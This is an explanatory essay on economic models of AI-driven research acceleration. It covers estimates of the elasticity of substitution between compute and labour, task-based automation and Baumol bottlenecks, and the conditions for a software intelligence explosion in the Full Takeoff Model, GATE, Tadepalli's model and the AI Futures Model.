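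In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, showed that one cannot recover both σ and the bias from the same time series without further assumptions. The round numbers above show why. Compute per employee rises 2.25-fold a year and relative pay rises 1.4-fold. Each σ in this table explains that history exactly, provided that compute's weight relative to labour's, γ/(1−γ), grows at the rate shown:

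| σ | Relative weight of compute is multiplied each year by |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1 (no bias) |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |

More years of similar data would not show which row is right, because every row would fit them equally well. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute regression gives the top row because it assumes no bias. Their frontier-experiment version in effect assumes a different bias. As training runs grow, a unit of compute covers a smaller share of a frontier experiment, and when σ is below 1 this raises compute's relative weight. At a σ of 0.6, the growth in training runs raises that weight 2.8-fold a year, the same rate as in the table.

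The two versions therefore imply different causes for the rise in compute per employee. This matters for forecasting because, with hardware fixed and no limit on AI labour, an explosion is possible under the top row but not under the bottom row.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency also bias the estimate. If better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the rental price. Correcting for this moves the raw-compute estimate towards 1. If efficiency triples each year and relative pay rises by 40%, the published estimate of 2.58 falls to about 1.4. The corrected σ can't fall below 1, because it is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1.

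Estimates from national statistics of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour can depend a lot on the assumption about bias. Oberfield and Raval report that a US study that assumed no bias found an elasticity of 1, while later studies that allowed for bias found 0.5 to 0.9. A study that compared countries found 1.25. Economists have worked on this question for decades, with far better data than anyone has on AI companies.

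Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, challenged the view that σ and the bias of technical change cannot both be estimated. They generated artificial data with known values of each and checked which methods could recover them. Estimating the production function and the cost-minimising conditions together worked best, whereas Whitfill and Wu rely on one equation. Normalising the production function, which means measuring every variable relative to a baseline, also helped. The weight γ is then the input's share of spending at that baseline, and no longer depends on the units of measurement.

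The 1978 result still holds under joint estimation, because the modeller has to assume that the bias follows a simple path, such as a constant rate of change. That assumption is hard to defend for AI research between 2014 and 2024, when methods changed abruptly several times. Joint estimation also needs a yearly series for output, but Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data on AI software give only an average growth rate.

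Economists can also use price differences unrelated to technology. Wages differ between towns, for example, so plants in the same industry face different prices while using similar methods. Oberfield and Raval build the figure for the whole economy from plant-level estimates of this kind. Whitfill and Wu try something similar in the last row of their checks, using only the part of each company's pay predicted by local wages for skilled workers. This guards against the possibility that better research tools raised both pay and the use of compute.

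But OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so the four companies cover only three local labour markets. Because the regressions compare each company with itself over time, local wages add little more than another upward trend. They also predict relative pay only weakly in the frontier-experiment regression, where the test statistic is 9.9, just below the usual minimum of 10.

### What other models assume

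*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) instead assumes a value of σ by using a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets it to 1. The paper sets compute's exponent to 0.20 because employees receive about 80% of the value added by American research organisations. With only one constant to fit for each measure of output, the function roughly tracks AI papers and patents over five decades, and benchmark scores and chess ratings over shorter periods. Computing power doubled about every two years, and papers and patents about every ten, as an exponent of 0.20 predicts.

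This looks like good evidence for Cobb-Douglas, but the result depends on how output is measured. Their benchmark scores double every 2.5 to 3 years. Suppose compute had a weight of 0.2 in 2017, after doubling every two years for 40 years while the number of researchers stayed constant. Output would then have doubled every 10 years under Cobb-Douglas, every 4.7 years at a σ of 0.87 and every 2.3 years at a σ of 0.5. The data would therefore favour Cobb-Douglas if output is measured in papers, but strong complements if it is measured by benchmark scores. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap differently, by the steep rise in AI's share of all computing in the 2010s.

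The compute exponent is just as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill put it at 0.67, based on a guess that AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute. Cutting compute tenfold would slow research by a factor of 1.6 with an exponent of 0.2, and by a factor of 4.7 with 0.67. The exponent also affects estimates of r. Compute at OpenAI grew faster than staff, so a larger exponent means faster growth in research effort and a lower r. Ho and Whitfill's figures give an r of about 0.96 with an exponent of 0.67, and would give about 1.17 with 0.2.

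Some models leave out one of the inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute is the main bottleneck because this is plausible and simplifies the equations, and acknowledges that the assumption rules out a software-only singularity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's finding that experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves experimental compute to future research. Both choices are reasonable ways to keep a model small, but they assume how easily labour can substitute for compute, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from data.

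### Experiments that could settle it

An experimenter can remove the identification problem by changing one input while holding the technology fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each one innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary each team's labour and compute. They list such a trial among the data they would like AI companies to produce, and they cite no completed one.

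Such an experiment would need to change compute by a lot. With equal weights on compute and labour, a team that keeps the same researchers would retain this share of its research effort:

| Compute cut to | σ = 2 | Cobb-Douglas | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 73% | 71% | 70% | 67% |
| a tenth | 43% | 32% | 29% | 18% |
| a hundredth | 30% | 10% | 7% | 2% |

After compute is halved, the four columns are almost the same. A single cut of any size also can't separate σ from γ, because a larger weight on compute would make the same cut reduce effort more, so the experimenter needs at least two cuts. Under Cobb-Douglas, the second tenfold cut reduces effort by the same proportion as the first, whereas if the inputs are complements, it reduces effort by a larger proportion.

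Research teams also differ greatly in what they achieve. If their output typically varies by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to compute, an experiment with full, half and quarter compute budgets would need about 2,000 teams per group to reliably distinguish a σ of 0.5 from Cobb-Douglas. With full, tenth and hundredth budgets, it would need about 90. Even with this wider range, distinguishing a σ of 0.87 from Cobb-Douglas, the choice that divides Kwa from the AI Futures Project, would take about 600 teams per group, more than any company could spare.

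Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ on AI agents instead of human researchers, which would be cheaper. A company could give thousands of copies of an agent the same research problem with different budgets, and copies differ less than people do. A σ measured on agents may also be more relevant to takeoff models, which are mainly about AI labour. But it would apply only to tasks the agents can already do, and the research that only people can do may depend on compute differently.

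Measuring research output is difficult even without varying compute. METR (2026) would ideally compare researchers' productivity with and without AI help, but considers it very hard to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately. An experiment that varied compute would have the same problem, since the value of a team's best idea may become clear only months later.

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments to test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. The answer would help to choose between raw compute and frontier experiments as the input. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson considers this question a crux in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. But a test at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, so Ho and Whitfill expect few organisations to be able to run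 one. They are also sceptical that experiments will solve the problem, because the models used to interpret the results may be wrong.

The cheapest option is to survey research managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the product of the first two speed-ups equals the third. A smaller product means the inputs are complements, and a larger one means they are substitutes. But with equal weights and no loss from duplicated work, the product is 1.78 at a σ of 0.5 and 1.96 at 0.87, compared with 2 under Cobb-Douglas, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about hundredfold increases would separate the three cases much better, since the products would be about 4, 45 and 100 respectively, but no manager has experience of such increases.

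For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster three, ten or thirty years' worth of progress might go with advanced AI, and how efficiency gains might get around a compute shortage. In the LessWrong discussion of Josephson's essay, one commenter guesses that a fifth of the compute would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress if the human researchers stayed the same. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, imply nearly the same figure, with a compute exponent of 0.43. The commenter converted the guess into an exponent by assuming Cobb-Douglas, so neither number can be used to test that assumption.

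## Choosing how automation enters the model

The explosion conditions in the earlier sections mostly assume that AI already does all the research. If a model switches to full automation on a single date, when AI labour is worth a thousand times that of the human researchers, research effort jumps a thousandfold at once. Most modellers avoid this jump by letting AI take over research task by task, so that progress speeds up before full automation. They then have to decide how much the tasks still done by people limit overall progress, and how fast the share of those tasks shrinks.

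### Zeira's tasks and Baumol's bottleneck

The economist Joseph Zeira described production as a set of tasks in 1998. Workers can do any task, and machines can do the ones that somebody has automated. If the tasks are equally important and combine by Cobb-Douglas, and machines do a fraction f of them, output is

Y = B K^f L^(1−f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is the level of technology. Automation raises the exponent on machines, which is also the share of income that goes to their owners. It raises long-run growth too, because extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. If B grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% when f is a third and by 2% when f is a half.

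In a Cobb-Douglas model, automation since the industrial revolution should have raised both growth and capital's share of income. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, object that both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. They replace Cobb-Douglas with a CES function in which tasks are complements (σ below 1), which introduces Baumol's cost disease. When machines make a task cheap and plentiful, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and tasks whose productivity grows slowly come to dominate total costs. Agriculture and manufacturing, for example, have both become highly automated while shrinking as a share of the economy. Capital's share can therefore stay stable if automation pushes it up about as fast as falling prices push it down. They suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and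 yet hard to improve".

Takeoff modellers use the same structure for research, with AI labour in place of machines. Let H be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, counted in human-researcher equivalents. AI labour spreads evenly over the fraction f of tasks that AI can do, so each of those tasks gets X/f. The people move to the remaining tasks, which get H/(1−f) each. Research effort is then

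R = [f (X/f)^ρ + (1−f) (H/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ = (σ−1)/σ. In the sections on compute and labour, σ measured how easily thinking could replace chips. Here it measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another.

### Ninety per cent automated

Suppose 100 researchers each work on one of 100 equally important tasks, and define their research effort as 1. If AI then does 90 of the tasks with unlimited labour, the 100 researchers move to the other ten, so each of those has ten people instead of one.

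If σ is 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for anything missing from another, and research goes at the pace of its slowest task. That pace has risen tenfold. If σ is 1/3, ρ is −2. The automated tasks drop out of the formula, because a huge number raised to the power −2 is practically zero. The human tasks contribute 0.1 × 10^(−2), or 0.001, and 0.001^(−1/2) is about 32. In general, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

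H (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61 the maximum is about 366 times the starting level. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no maximum.

Actual AI labour is limited, and the forms differ much less when there is little of it:

| σ | AI labour 9 × human | 100 × | 1,000 × | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.61 | 10 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 87 | 694 | no limit |

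The first column is the same in every row because nine units of AI labour spread over 90 tasks give each of those tasks as much labour as people give each of theirs. No task is scarcer than another, so σ has no effect.

The bottleneck also limits the gain from extra AI labour. At σ = 0.61 and with a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by only 0.31%, while 1% more human labour raises it by 0.69%, even though people do only a tenth of the tasks.

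Automating nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks raises the ceiling by the same factor again. At 99% automation, the ceiling is 100 at σ = 0, 1,000 at σ = 1/3, and about 134,000 at σ = 0.61. The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter a great deal for a takeoff.

The ceiling also depends on σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, lists the values that modellers have used, which they took from economists' estimates of substitution between capital and labour across whole economies. At 90% automation, the 0.67 that Davidson used in 2023 gives a ceiling of about 1,100, and the 0.5 in a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives a ceiling of 100. Epoch AI's GATE model uses 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83 that gives ceilings from 16 to about 760,000.

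### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model puts this structure into a simulation of the whole economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital, labour, effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency), the current level of automation and a productivity term. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the economy has in the next time step. Better chips and software allow larger training runs, which automate more tasks in all three functions. Labour and the productivity terms follow paths set in advance.

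The model measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in producing goods and services to the point where it could do all of them. If full automation arrives before 2100, the median simulation takes 3.6 years. The median date for full automation is 2045. These results come from a 2023 model with parameters its builders chose, so the duration is more useful today than the date.

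Davidson has said that CES gives a slower takeoff than Cobb-Douglas, because the tasks AI still can't do hold progress back more. These include tasks that need equipment, such as running experiments, as well as tasks that need people. The table shows the same effect. When AI does 90% of the tasks and there is a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, research is more than three times faster under Cobb-Douglas than at σ = 0.61, and about 22 times faster than at σ = 1/3. The difference vanishes once AI can do everything, because every task then gets the same amount of work and R = X + H for any σ. CES therefore delays the approach to full automation without changing what happens after it, unless some tasks, such as experiments, remain bottlenecks.

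He chose different values of ρ for the three functions, so that bottlenecks limit goods and services much more than research. He reasoned that billions of copies of the smartest minds running at 100 times human speed could probably speed up research a great deal, but with today's technology they could not increase the supply of goods nearly as much. The ordering is a reasonable judgement, but this thought experiment doesn't determine the values of ρ.

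The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. Davidson calls this unrealistic and thinks that modelling the delay would slow takeoff. He thinks the effect would be smaller in AI research than in the wider economy, because he doesn't expect AI to automate one research job completely without automating the others.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users test this assumption. It simulates the world economy, with a planner who divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital, and divides compute between training larger models and running "digital workers". Tasks are complements, as in the Full Takeoff Model. By default, people move freely to tasks that AI cannot do, but users can instead assume that people are tied to their original task and stop contributing when AI takes it over.

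In the example with 100 researchers, the alternative leaves one person on each of the ten human tasks and 90 people idle. Every ceiling falls by a factor of ten, to 37 at σ = 0.61, 3.2 at σ = 1/3, and 1 at σ = 0, where automating 90% of research achieves nothing. Epoch AI expects the choice to have only a modest effect on output growth. That is plausible early on, since the ceilings differ by a factor of 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, but they differ by a factor of 100 when it does 99%.

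### How few tasks are enough

Under Cobb-Douglas, an explosion doesn't require full automation. Research effort is proportional to X^f, and on fixed chips X is proportional to the level of technology, A, so growth accelerates if r × f exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, near the low end of the central estimates for AI software, AI has to do 83% of the tasks, and if r is 1.9, it has to do 53%.

Davidson's 2026 paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, gives a far lower figure. Under Cobb-Douglas, automating about 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The paper treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop, where discoveries in one field speed up research in others.

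A rough calculation shows why this lowers the threshold so much. Suppose better software and better chips both increase AI labour, and AI does the same fraction f of the research on each. The two returns then add, and the condition becomes f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chip density implies an r of 5. Adding 1.2 for software puts the threshold at 16%, close to the published figure even though this version has only two sectors.

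Crossing the threshold means that growth will accelerate, but not necessarily quickly. In the toy equation Ȧ = kA^p, a p of 1.01 and a starting growth rate of 40% a year give a singularity after 250 years. New chips also take years to design and manufacture, so feedback through hardware is slow. An economy just past the 13% threshold could be on an explosive path in the mathematical sense for decades before anyone noticed.

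The 13% figure also depends heavily on Cobb-Douglas. With 13% of research tasks automated and a billion times as much AI labour as human labour, research effort rises about 22-fold under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.61 it can't rise by more than 43%, however much AI labour there is. Whenever tasks are complements, automating a fixed share of them produces a one-off gain, and growth then slows unless the share keeps rising. The speed of automation therefore matters as well as its extent. Tadepalli notes that Davidson and his co-authors study this question with a separate task model.

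If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling on research effort rises by 31% a year at σ = 0.61 and by 11% a year at σ = 0. Both rates are steady, so for growth in the ceiling to accelerate into an explosion, better AI has to speed up automation itself.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the strongest case that bottlenecks will be slow to clear. They call tasks with σ below 1 "weak links". Using 70 years of data for the American economy and about 40 years for selected industries, they find that the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. Over 70 years, a gap of that size makes machines about eight times better relative to people. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to rapidly improving machines.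 A summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes about half of past growth to automation.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. They assume that the tasks people automate next are on average the ones with the highest labour costs, so each step relieves one of the tighter bottlenecks. Even so, the acceleration is slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives two of their figures: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

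Weak links limit how much automating a single task can raise output. If AI does an unlimited amount of a task that accounts for 2% of spending, total output rises by 2% at σ = 0.5. Under Cobb-Douglas, a millionfold increase in the same task would raise output by about 32%, and further increases would keep raising it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

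In the fastest simulated scenario, where AI brings the pace of Moore's law to everything, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider. The dispute is therefore partly over dates, which a better automation curve could settle, and partly over how much the tasks not yet automated matter.

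Bottlenecks in the whole economy aren't necessarily bottlenecks in AI research. Building houses and caring for patients, for example, limit GDP but not the writing of better training code. But research has its own tasks that AI can't do, and these can still limit overall progress, so a modeller who uses Cobb-Douglas for research has to argue that AI researchers can work around them.

### Two conditions for an explosion

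Tadepalli objects to models that describe research labour with a single number. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system shouldn't be able to replace a strong one.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the fraction f of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output AI gets from a unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Both improve with A, the level of AI technology:

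1 − f = A^(−μ)

X = X₀ A^ε

In the first equation, a 1% rise in A shrinks the human share of tasks by μ%. In the second, it raises AI labour by ε% if the number of chips is fixed. Since A^(−μ) is never zero, AI never does all the research in this model.

Research effort faces two limits. It can't exceed the total labour available, H + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^ε. Nor can it exceed the ceiling from the 90% example, which in this notation is H × A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows as fast as the slower of the two. Putting this into Jones's law of motion gives an explosion if and only if both of these hold:

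- εr > 1. Tadepalli calls the left-hand side the efficiency returns.
- μr/(1−σ) > 1. These are the capability returns.

If only the first condition holds, AI does a vast amount of work on its own tasks, but the human tasks limit overall progress. If only the second holds, AI can do nearly every task, but the same chips are spread over more and more of them. For example, with 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 100, research effort never exceeds 200, even if AI can do 99.9% of the tasks.

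Both conditions can hold even if people always have some tasks left to do. Suppose each doubling of A doubles AI labour and cuts the human share of tasks by 40%. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling then rises 3.7-fold with each doubling, faster than AI labour grows, so people stop limiting the pace.

### An explosion in 49% of draws

Nobody can measure A directly, but the returns are ratios of growth rates that people can measure, if past progress was steady. Efficiency returns equal the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Staff at frontier AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four published estimates, giving half the weight to the first:

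| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language-model training that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

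The average is 2.5-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. This is barely above the threshold, and different weightings would put it on either side. The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. Counting experiment compute as an input, as Ho and Whitfill do, raises the growth of effort to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the returns to 0.8.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that a model with a horizon of h hours can do every task shorter than h and none longer.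 The automated share is then the share of all working hours that goes into tasks shorter than h.

To extrapolate this share, he assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). Fitting the tail to the human completion times in METR's test suite gives k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he counts only the 46% of that growth he attributes to software, because chips stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

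This margin may be less comfortable than it looks, because the tail estimate is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If the Pareto form were right, k would be about the same wherever the tail is taken to begin, but it is 0.52 with a cutoff at one hour, 0.73 at two hours and 1.31 at four. A test suite with no week-long tasks would produce this pattern, because the missing tasks make the tail look thinner than it is. AI research includes projects that take weeks, so the true k may well be lower than 1.31. With k = 0.52 and the other values unchanged, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall below 1 if σ is also below about 0.47.

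METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, so real projects may be harder for AI than tests of the same length. This would change the returns only if the gap between tests and real work is widening, because the returns depend on how fast the horizon grows, not on its level.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

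| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the input ranges to span published estimates. The ranges are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. A more robust finding is that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

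Many of these explosions would be slow. Suppose the central estimates hold, with λ at 1 and AI labour already dominating research, and efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year. The first doubling then takes nine months, and each later one takes about 4% less time than the one before. After five years progress is only 1.4 times as fast as at the start, and A reaches infinity after about 17 years. This counts as an explosion under Tadepalli's definition but not under Davidson's, which requires a 100,000-fold gain within a year.

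Because Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, his model tests only whether AI labour could sustain an explosion. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it excludes the explosions driven by superhuman research taste that feature in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The first omission makes an explosion look more likely, and the second makes it look less likely. His growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, whereas the running-cost estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

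### Curves from capability to the automated share

Tadepalli's power law is one of several curves that could link the level of AI technology to the share of tasks automated. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the automated share follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. AI automates nothing new until effective compute passes a threshold, and after that each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points until the share reaches 100%. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold and AI already does 10% of the tasks, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 points. Going from 99% to 100% then takes 11% more compute. Epoch AI chose this curve for simplicity and says that GATE would work with any other.

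A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, fastest at 50% automation, and slowly again as it approaches 100%, which it never reaches. If the modeller instead sets the upper limit above 100%, say at 105%, and cuts the curve off at 100%, full automation arrives at a finite level of technology.

The choice matters for dates even when the curves agree about the past. Suppose they all match Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research AI does, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If A keeps growing at a constant rate, the curves reach later milestones after this many months, counting from August:

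| Curve | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with limit 105% | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Logistic with limit 100% | 5 | 8 | never |
| Straight line | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Power law | 34 | 74 | never |

None of these is a forecast, because two self-assessed figures, five months apart, are a poor basis for one, and work that AI does largely on its own is not quite the same as tasks that AI can do. The power law comes out slowest partly because it poorly describes the early stages, when the human share has hardly begun to fall. Tadepalli fits his power law only to long tasks. At his calibrated rate, with compute still growing, the human share would fall from 74% to 10% in about ten months and to 1% in about 20.

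The ordinary logistic and the power law behave more alike in the long run than the table suggests. Once AI does most tasks, a logistic curve in the logarithm of A cuts the human share of tasks by a constant factor with each doubling of A, as the power law does. Both therefore lead to Tadepalli's two conditions, with the steepness of the logistic replacing μ.

Curves that reach 100% automation remove the capability condition. After full automation, research effort is X + H and only the efficiency condition matters. That condition holds in 56% of Tadepalli's simulation draws, so replacing his curve with one that reaches 100% would raise the share of explosions from 49% to 56%. The change is small because his capability estimates are high. If k were 0.52 and σ were 0.4, with his central estimates for everything else, the capability condition would fail, and an explosion would be possible only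 with a curve that reaches 100%.

An automation curve could also level off below 100%, if some part of research always needs a person. This rules out a singularity for any σ below 1, because the ceiling on research effort stops rising. But if people keep only 1% of the tasks, the ceiling is 1,000 times today's effort at σ = 1/3 and 134,000 times at σ = 0.61, so research could still accelerate greatly before reaching it.

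## What the equations decide before any data are fitted

Two automation curves can agree about 2026 and disagree by years about full automation. Rival laws of motion, and rival ways of combining compute and labour, can do the same. A modeller can find out how much of a forecast comes from such choices before fitting anything, using three checks:

1. Push the inputs to their limits. Let AI labour go to infinity on a fixed stock of chips, let computing power go to infinity while the staff stays the same, or run the equations backwards in time. At the extremes most parameters stop mattering, and the form determines the result. Lifland used this check when he rejected Cobb-Douglas because infinite compute would bring infinite progress.
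2. Hold the calibration fixed and swap the form. Pick the quantities that data can inform, such as today's growth rate, make every candidate equation match them, and compare the forecasts.
3. Run the model on its assumed ranges before fitting. Draw the parameters at random from the values that seem plausible and look at the forecasts that come out. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check.

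The third check matters because fitting can only select from forecasts that the ranges already contain. If every draw ends in an explosion, the fitted model will too, whatever the data are.

### Explosion or not, by β and σ

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, experiments use raw computing power, and λ is above 0. Pushing A to infinity shows when growth is singular:

| | σ below 1 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ above 1 |
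|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | never | always | always |
| β above 0 | never | if r exceeds 1/(1−γ) | if r exceeds 1 |

The table combines the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for each σ with the choice between Romer's law and Jones's. Four of the six cells contain no parameter. The two with σ below 1 contain none because research effort has a ceiling, and the two that say "always" contain none because ideas do not get harder to find. In a model with σ at 0.9, measuring r to two decimal places would therefore not help determine whether the model explodes.

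This also limits the probabilities that a model can produce. Suppose a modeller is sure that β is above 0 and spreads σ smoothly over a range, with 70% of the probability below 1. The chance of an explosion then can't exceed 30%, however strong the evidence for a high r. A smooth distribution also gives zero probability to σ being exactly 1, so a model falls in the Cobb-Douglas column only if the modeller assumes that value.

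Cases marked "never" in the table can still involve alarming acceleration. With β at 0, λ at 1, equal weights and a ρ of −0.155, the growth rate climbs towards 87 times its present level. Software efficiency that now triples in a year would then triple every four days, even though the equation stays finite. If β is above 0, the growth rate eventually falls again, so how alarming the acceleration is depends on the parameters.

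### Three curves with the same present

For the second check, take three equations for the growth rate of A, written g:

- a power law, g = A^0.5
- a capped form, g = 10A^k/(A^k + 9), with k = 5/9
- the A log A form, g = 1 + 0.5 ln A

At A = 1, all three forms have a growth rate of 100% a year and a slope of 0.5, so a 1% rise in A lifts the growth rate to 100.5%. The capped form can never grow at more than ten times today's rate. It belongs in the top left cell of the table because a CES function with σ ≈ 0.64 and β = 0 produces exactly this curve. The power law fits the bottom right cell, for example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

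Adding up dA/(gA), the time needed for each small step, gives the number of years to a given gain:

| Gain in A | Power law | Capped form | A log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Trillion-fold | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Under the power law, the time to reach A is 2(1 − 1/√A) years, which is always less than two years. Under the A log A form, it is 2 ln(1 + 0.5 ln A) years, which grows without limit as A increases, but extremely slowly.

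After the first year, A has reached 4.0 under the power law, 3.9 under the capped form and 3.7 under A log A. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms differ by far more than that, so after a year of observation a forecaster still could not tell whether a million-fold gain would take one more year or three.

Replacing the power law with A log A delays the million-fold gain as much as cutting the slope by more than half. For comparison, a power law takes 3.0 years to reach a million if its slope is 0.33, and 4.1 years if its slope is 0.23. A modeller who reports a range for the slope but keeps the power law leaves out an uncertainty of about the same size.

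The ranking of the forms also depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The A log A curve is slower than the capped curve for about six and a half years and faster after that. By then A has risen 10^21-fold, so the later ranking doesn't matter in practice.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, too many to judge by looking at the equations. Its core is a loop:

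1. Effective compute, the measure of AI capability, equals the leading company's training compute multiplied by its software efficiency.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows a logistic curve with an upper limit of 105%. The tasks combine with a ρ of −2, or a σ of 1/3.
3. Coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so total coding labour counts only as roughly its square root.
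4. Coding labour combines with experiment compute in a CES function, with a median ρ of −0.155.
5. Research taste multiplies the result and gives research effort.
6. Research effort raises software efficiency through Jones's law, which feeds back into effective compute.

The AI Futures Project divides the forecast into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste. In the third, AI passes superintelligence and keeps improving itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

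Several of these parameters work as switches between functional forms:

| Parameter | On one side | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling difficulty growth factor, d | below 1: time horizons become infinite | 1 or above: they stay finite |
| Upper limit of the automation curve | above 100%: AI takes over all coding | 100% or below: people always keep some |
| ρ for compute and labour | below 0: labour alone hits a ceiling | 0: no ceiling |
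| Growth of taste, m, against β | m above β: taste alone sustains an explosion | m below β: its effect fades |

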